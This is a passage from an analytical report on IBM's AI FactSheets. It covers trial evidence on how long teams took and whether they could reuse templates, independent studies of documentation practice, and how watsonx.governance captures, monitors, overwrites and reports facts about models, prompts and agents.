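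The ten consumers included no model validators and no patients, although three of the four models made predictions about people's health and Richards and colleagues had recommended involving the people a model affects. The trial therefore supports a claim about colleagues who need to understand, sell or improve a model, but it cannot show whether the FactSheets would help a patient question a prediction.

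### How long it took

Team members reported spending between 6 and 24 hours each on the template and the FactSheet, including meetings and research. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), the researchers' summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives this range as the time needed for a single FactSheet, but the detailed figures are per person. The two members interviewed about the fraud model spent 15 and 24 hours, or 39 in total. The three who worked on the mortality model spent 8, 10 and 15 hours, or 33 in total.

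A finished FactSheet thus took most of a working week, not counting the time of the consumers who commented on it. Team members complained most often that those consumers were hard to schedule. One also spent much of her time reading old documents to find which ones held the facts she needed. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that any documentation takes time and that this amount may be normal, but they had no measurements of the organisation's earlier practice to compare it with.

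Richards and colleagues had reported early results from three IBM teams a few months earlier. The teams were enthusiastic and said that having a particular reader in mind gave their documentation a purpose it had lacked. They spent up to 24 working hours on a complete FactSheet, about half of that time collecting feedback from consumers and revising the content. The two papers probably describe some of the same people, because the healthcare teams also worked for IBM, reported the same 24-hour maximum and praised the same step. Neither paper confirms this overlap, but it would be unwise to count the results as two independent successes.

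### Reusing the first template

Designing a separate template for every model would take a lot of work, so it matters whether teams can share one. The fraud team's template had at least 25 fields, grouped into sections for overview, intended use, data and model, performance, and practical considerations. One field was for the conditions in which people should stop using the model. The team also drew up a six-week schedule, because the website had no guidance on how long the process should take.

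The other teams started from this template. Piorkowski and colleagues report that it needed very little further work, although the models differed in type, purpose and maturity. Basic facts such as purpose, training data, inputs and outputs carried over from IBM's earlier examples, while fields such as the medical area were specific to healthcare. The researchers expect this "base plus extensions" approach to become the usual one.

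The hours only partly support the expectation that a template saves time. One draft based on the template took 6 to 8 hours, but another took one data scientist 24, as much as anyone had spent on the original. The same data scientist had spent only 8 hours on the mortality model, though as one of three people. Someone using a template doesn't have to choose the questions but still has to find the answers.

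Only one of the three reuses had reached consumers by the time of the interviews. Two of the three people who assessed the mortality FactSheet found nothing missing. This is encouraging, but three people are far too few to settle whether a shared template meets the needs of a new model's readers. The fraud team's failed shortcut had also begun with a borrowed template, but the later teams had the advantage of borrowing theirs from colleagues in the same organisation, who had already consulted its consumers.

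### Evidence from outside IBM

No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the seven-step method or compared IBM's FactSheets with another form of documentation. Such experiments are rare across the field. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who develop or manage AI systems. Of these, 106 included interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

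Deng and colleagues found that documentation had become more routine since 2023 and counted towards some employees' performance targets. Practitioners still complained of inconsistent standards between teams, unclear responsibility for the work and models that changed too fast for documents to keep up. Some feared that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise. Three months was too short for the healthcare teams to run into the problem of upkeep, so a longer study might find that the documentation took more work or contained more out-of-date facts.

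The nearest independent evidence concerns the GovAI Coalition's vendor form, which derives from IBM's catalogue template. Kuehnert and colleagues examined the 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people at vendors and public agencies. Vendors often treated the form as a chance to advertise, whereas agencies hoped to use it to assess quality. Sixteen forms earned the top score for explaining the system's purpose and limits, but 22 earned the lowest score for information about training data.

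Some vendors had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and didn't know what data that model was trained on. Interviewing fact producers, as step 2 requires, would reveal this gap early but could not fill it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works best as the start of a conversation, with audits or trials to follow. They were independent of IBM but had volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders.

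*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a participatory method used at Geneva University Hospitals with 29 respondents, 13 of whom had never come across the idea of AI transparency. The respondents wanted more transparency the more deeply AI intervened in care, from informing a patient up to treatment. This supports asking about the decision a reader faces, as step 1 does. Several solutions the participants accepted, such as notices about data handling and stronger external audits, also reflected the concerns of a round table of legal specialists. A FactSheets Team that consulted different people might well end up with a different template.

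Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) show in *RiskRAG* how researchers can test documentation by giving readers a decision to make. They first examined 450,000 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that only 14% discussed risks, and that 96% of those had copied the discussion from other cards. Their tool, also called RiskRAG, searches earlier model cards and reports of real incidents to draft a list of risks and remedies for particular uses of a model.

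Rao and colleagues first had 50 developers argue for adopting a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to a standard model card for the task. They then had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals choose between two models for work in the media industry. With RiskRAG reports, participants gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously. The researchers were testing their own invention, and participants could still have argued well for the wrong model. But the researchers compared two documents on the same task, which neither IBM study did with actual readers of FactSheets.

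## How IBM's software collects and reports the facts

IBM began turning FactSheets into a product without waiting for such tests. On 9 December 2020, six months after its researchers published the seven steps, IBM (2020) announced plans to add "AI Factsheets" to Watson Studio, its software for building models, over the following year. In a company blog post the same day, Dobrin (2020) promised three features that the 2019 study had recommended: a template that defines which facts to collect, automatic capture of those facts throughout the AI lifecycle, and reports in several formats for colleagues and outside audiences.

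In January 2022, IBM released AI Factsheets on the cloud version of Cloud Pak for Data, its data and AI platform, as part of Watson Knowledge Catalog, a tool for organising company data (IBM 2022). By version 4.7.3 of the platform, AI Factsheets had become a separate service, according to IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*. IBM launched watsonx.governance, its AI governance product, in late 2023. From version 4.8.3 of the platform, customers could install AI Factsheets either as part of watsonx.governance or on its own, according to the later edition of that document.

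That choice is now largely gone. *What's New in IBM Software Hub 5.4* (Karishma, 2026) introduced the current version of the underlying platform in June 2026. In the matching edition of *AI Factsheets*, IBM tells customers that it stopped supporting stand-alone installations with version 5.3.0 and that they must move to watsonx.governance. But the same page still describes the stand-alone service as an option and puts its permanent removal in "an upcoming release". Existing stand-alone copies therefore probably still run, but without support. AI Factsheets continues as a component of watsonx.governance. IBM's release notes for 5.4 list only fixes for AI Factsheets but several new features for watsonx.governance.

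### From a request to a report

IBM illustrates the process with a sample project for a car insurer. As IBM describes it, the project contains three prompts for large language models. One summarises a claim, another extracts details such as the make and model of the car, and the last suggests what the insurance agent might do. Each is a prompt template, a reusable instruction with gaps for text that changes, such as the claim itself. A prompt goes through these steps:

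1. A business user creates an AI use case, the record of a business problem under which the software tracks models and prompts. It starts as a draft in an inventory, a shared list of use cases.
2. The user gets approval, if the organisation requires it. An email is enough, or the organisation can add a place in the use case for uploading a signed document. The user then sends a link to a prompt engineer.
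3. The engineer writes the prompt and attaches it to an "approach", meaning one way of solving the problem. The software starts tracking the prompt and copies its details into a record that IBM calls a factsheet.
4. A validator runs the prompt on test data. The software adds the results to the factsheet and shows the prompt in the Validate phase of the use case, where previously it was in Develop.
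5. An engineer puts the prompt into production and sets up monitoring. The prompt moves to the Operate phase, and the software adds facts about its deployment and performance.
6. Anyone who needs a copy exports a report. IBM's *Setting up an AI use case* offers a basic report with the facts visible on two overview screens, and a full report with everything about the use case and its models, prompts and deployments.

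IBM's software records facts about a tracked prompt whenever someone saves, evaluates or deploys it, so nobody has to remember weeks later which settings they used. The data scientist in the 2019 study who spent two days reconstructing a dataset needed a similar automatic record.

The software works out a prompt's phase from where the prompt is stored and whether someone has evaluated it. The owner of the use case updates its status by hand, for example to "Ready for AI asset approval" or "In operation", so the status may not match the prompt's phase. If the owner forgets to update the status, a prompt could be processing real claims while the use case still shows it as awaiting approval.

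### What the software records and what people enter

The table summarises what IBM lists for a prompt and for a machine-learning model trained with AutoAI, its tool for building models automatically.

| Kind of fact | Prompt | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, description, input and variables; use case, approach and version number | Name, ID, type, software used and structure of the inputs |
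| Origin | Name and provider of the foundation model; settings, such as how the model chooses its next word | Project, source of the training data and the pipeline that produced the model |
| Performance | Results of the latest evaluation | Accuracy and other quality measures, fairness, drift, explanations and any custom measures |
| Use | Deployment details | Deployment details, number of requests, volume of data, speed, delay and users |

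People can also attach documents to a prompt's factsheet.

AutoAI is a favourable example because IBM's own tool trained the model and already has the facts. The software also accepts models from other suppliers, and developers can send it facts through a Python library. This resembles the open programming interface that the 2019 study recommended.

The list of facts for the prompt includes the foundation model and its provider, but not the model's training data. Automatic capture can't retrieve facts that the provider doesn't disclose. Vendors had run into the same problem with the GovAI Coalition's form.

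People supply the facts about why a model exists. Whoever creates a use case has to name it and choose an inventory, but the description of the business problem, the level of risk and the links to supporting documents are optional. An insurer could therefore have a complete record of a prompt's settings but no statement of what the prompt is for, which is the first question in IBM's own catalogue template. IBM's lists also have no standard entry for the conditions in which a model performs poorly, so each organisation has to decide whether to ask about them. In 2020, data scientists found that this was the least complete part of IBM's example FactSheets.

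Organisations can request more information by adding custom facts. IBM's *Adding custom facts to a factsheet* explains that an administrator can define a new field for use cases or models and number it to set its position in the factsheet. A bank might add "Known weaknesses" and put it at the top. The software can't assess the quality of the answer. In one workshop, IBM tells learners to "insert any random value" in some fields before creating a use case. This is harmless in a class, but an employee in a hurry could also enter random values at work.

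IBM's software collects facts automatically, but only about models "you explicitly track", according to IBM's *AI Governance*. To track a model that is ready to deploy, someone has to open its details and click "Track this model", according to IBM's *Enabling model tracking with AI factsheets*. If nobody does, the model has no factsheet, and a reader of the inventory will not know that it exists. IBM has begun to address this. Its *SSYOK8*, the 2026 index to its cloud documentation, lists pages on discovering AI systems automatically and on governing "shadow AI", which usually means systems that staff use without official approval.

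### Monitoring and risk management

IBM says watsonx.governance combines AI Factsheets with two of its older products. Watson OpenScale measures how models perform, and OpenPages helps organisations manage risk and compliance.

With OpenScale, an organisation sets thresholds and receives an alert when a model crosses one. IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* gives examples such as a model that falls below a fairness threshold and a language model that produces abusive text or reveals personal information. For a model that answers requests as they arrive, OpenScale by default checks quality and fairness every hour and drift once a day. The results go into the factsheet. Thresholds also partly meet a request from two consumers in the healthcare trial, who wanted to know which scores were good or bad, because a threshold shows what the organisation considered acceptable.

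These measurements depend on data that people supply. IBM's *Evaluating AI models* explains that the software needs examples with known correct answers to measure quality. For the insurer's first prompt, these could be claims paired with good summaries. If the insurer picks short, clearly written claims, the software will correctly record a score that overstates how well the prompt works.

IBM also restricts its fairness evaluation for generative AI to prompts that sort text into categories. None of the insurer's three prompts does this. If the first one left out important details more often when the customer wrote in poor English, the standard fairness evaluation would not show it, and the insurer would have to design its own measure. This restriction could encourage people to give the old answer that bias is "not applicable".

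OpenPages adds a review procedure through a component called the Governance console. Employees answer questionnaires about a use case, the console assigns a risk score, and a workflow passes the use case to the people who must approve it. The console and AI Factsheets then exchange facts automatically. Approval through the console has more force than approval by email, but the console is optional in the cloud version. The questionnaires also rely on employees to recognise the risks, although IBM provides a reference list, the AI Risk Atlas, to help.

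### AI agents

In an AI agent, a model chooses and carries out actions, often by calling other software. A factsheet for the model alone omits much of what the agent can do. An insurer, for example, would also need to know whether the agent can read customer files, approve a payment or only draft a letter.

Since mid-2025, IBM has extended watsonx.governance to cover AI agents, mostly outside AI Factsheets. IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* reports that on 26 June 2025 the company gave the Governance console a separate type of record for agents and a workflow for bringing a new agent into the organisation, and added risks specific to agents to the Risk Atlas. Its January 2026 edition reports that on 12 December 2025 IBM added a risk questionnaire about the agent and the training, inputs and outputs of its underlying model, and monitoring for agents built with watsonx Orchestrate,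 IBM's agent software. The monitoring continuously collects traces of what each agent did. Version 5.4 then added a type of record for the tools that agents call, and libraries to hold the records of tools and agents.

By contrast, IBM's *Tracking assets in an AI use case* lists only prompts, machine-learning models, Python functions and external models as things to track in a factsheet. The 2026 index has pages on tracking the same four, and its pages on viewing agents are under the Governance console. An agent's documentation therefore probably consists of a questionnaire, monitoring data and perhaps factsheets for the prompts it uses. Anyone who wants a single account of the agent has to combine these, although the healthcare consumers most valued having the facts in one place.

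The questionnaire is also limited because its questions are the same for every use of an agent. An agent may be harmless when it drafts letters but risky when it can reject claims, so the insurer still has to assess each use separately.

### Overwritten results

The software departs most clearly from the research in that a factsheet holds only the most recent activity in each category. If a validator tests a deployed prompt before its release and someone evaluates it again in production, the second set of results replaces the first. IBM describes the resulting factsheet as a complete record of the asset's current state.

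That description comes from the documentation as it stood in February 2025. The release notes for April to June 2025, October 2025 to January 2026, and version 5.4 list no change to the rule, so it probably still applies.

Overwriting conflicts with the researchers' "write once" rule. An organisation can still give each changed prompt its own factsheet by saving it as a new asset. Approaches have version numbers, and IBM suggests keeping a stable version in one approach while experimenting in another. Keeping every test result is harder because the software itself replaces earlier results.

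The difference matters when someone questions a past decision. If the claims prompt scored badly on handwritten claims in March, a manager approved it anyway, and the factsheet contained only production results by June, an investigator could not tell from the factsheet what the manager knew. With hourly monitoring, the earlier results might disappear within a day of release.

Other records may survive. IBM's *Reviewing evaluation results* describes a history of OpenScale evaluations for models not yet in production, and charts of results over a chosen period. An exported report also preserves the factsheet as it was on the day of export. The safest routine would be to export a full report at each approval and store it where the development team can't alter it. IBM recommends reports for preserving records, but the process it describes doesn't require users to export one before approval.

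Deletion creates a similar problem. IBM advises customers to delete assets from their projects once they take them out of service. The use case still lists the deleted assets, in grey, but in an earlier version of the software users could no longer open them, according to IBM's *Viewing model and deployment details with AI Factsheets*. If that is still the case, the facts about a retired model would be available only in reports that someone had already exported. People often challenge a decision long after it was made, when the model may already have been replaced.

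### Templates without the interviews

Dobrin's template survives in the software as custom facts, which determine what the organisation collects, and report templates, which determine which of those facts a reader receives. An inventory's administrator can change the fields in a report, so a regulator and a sales team could get different documents from the same facts. The 2019 study proposed much the same arrangement.

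The software provides less support for the first step of the seven-step method, interviewing the people who will use the FactSheet. IBM's instructions for custom facts begin with opening the console and choosing a group of fields, so someone must already have decided which facts to ask for. IBM mentions that some companies want a standard set of details but does not suggest how to find out whether those details help anyone. The questionnaires in the Governance console collect answers from people who propose or build systems, but not information about what FactSheet readers need.

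An organisation could still conduct the interviews itself and enter the results as custom facts and report templates. A validator could also point out a missing fact in the console's comments, where users have been able to tag one another since April 2025. But the default categories make this work easy to skip, because the software produces a respectable-looking document without it. A team that accepts IBM's defaults could repeat the healthcare data scientist's failed shortcut, and may never discover the mistake unless someone asks readers what they think.

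### Trusting what a company reports about itself

Hind and colleagues asked in 2019 whether anyone should believe facts that a company reports about itself. Automatic logging partly addresses this concern. When the software copies a score directly from an evaluation, nobody can mistype it, round it up or attach it to the wrong model by accident. The software also records details that a developer might forget, such as prompt settings. This may be enough for colleagues who trust one another and only need a reliable record.

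The company still controls most of what determines the result. It decides which models to track, which examples to test them on, which groups to compare for fairness and where to set the thresholds. When a model falls below a threshold, IBM's first recommendation is to update the threshold "if appropriate", for example after a change in regulations or expectations. That can be legitimate, but a company could also lower the threshold until its model passes. Because a factsheet keeps only the latest results, a team could also repeat an evaluation on different test data until it gets a good result.

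The outsider also usually sees only a PDF, which the company may have removed fields from, and cannot compare it with the facts stored in the system. An auditor with access to the test data, the evaluation history and the inventory could check much more, including whether the company left any models out. Logging does not replace such an audit, but it would make one quicker, since the auditor would not have to reconstruct every model's history from notebooks and emails.

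### Evidence that the software helps

On its marketing page *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance*, IBM calls factsheets "nutritional labels" for models and promises fewer manual errors and faster AI development, but the page gives no measurements to support either promise. In 2022 IBM also told customers that automatic collection would free data scientists from writing long documents. The promise of fewer manual errors is plausible for facts that the software copies directly.

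Dobrin cited a survey that IBM had commissioned from the polling company Morning Consult, in which 68% of AI professionals at larger companies believed that their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on documentation. This suggests a demand for relief but does not show that AI Factsheets provides it. The survey also found that 84% agreed that consumers prefer companies that are open about their AI. Because the respondents were AI professionals, this is poor evidence of what consumers do.

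The customer stories are no stronger as evidence. Dobrin described how the software might help a hypothetical telecommunications company, and IBM now uses an example bank called Golden Bank. The 2020 announcement included a real customer, Regions Bank, which reported more confidence in its models' predictions after monitoring them with OpenScale. But AI Factsheets was not yet on sale, so the bank was describing a different component.

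No independent study appears to have measured how many organisations use AI Factsheets, how much time it saves or whether readers of its factsheets make better decisions. When IBM's own teams made factsheets, they spent about half their time on consumers' feedback and revisions. Automatic capture could shorten the other half, when people search for facts and write them down, but probably not the time spent consulting readers.
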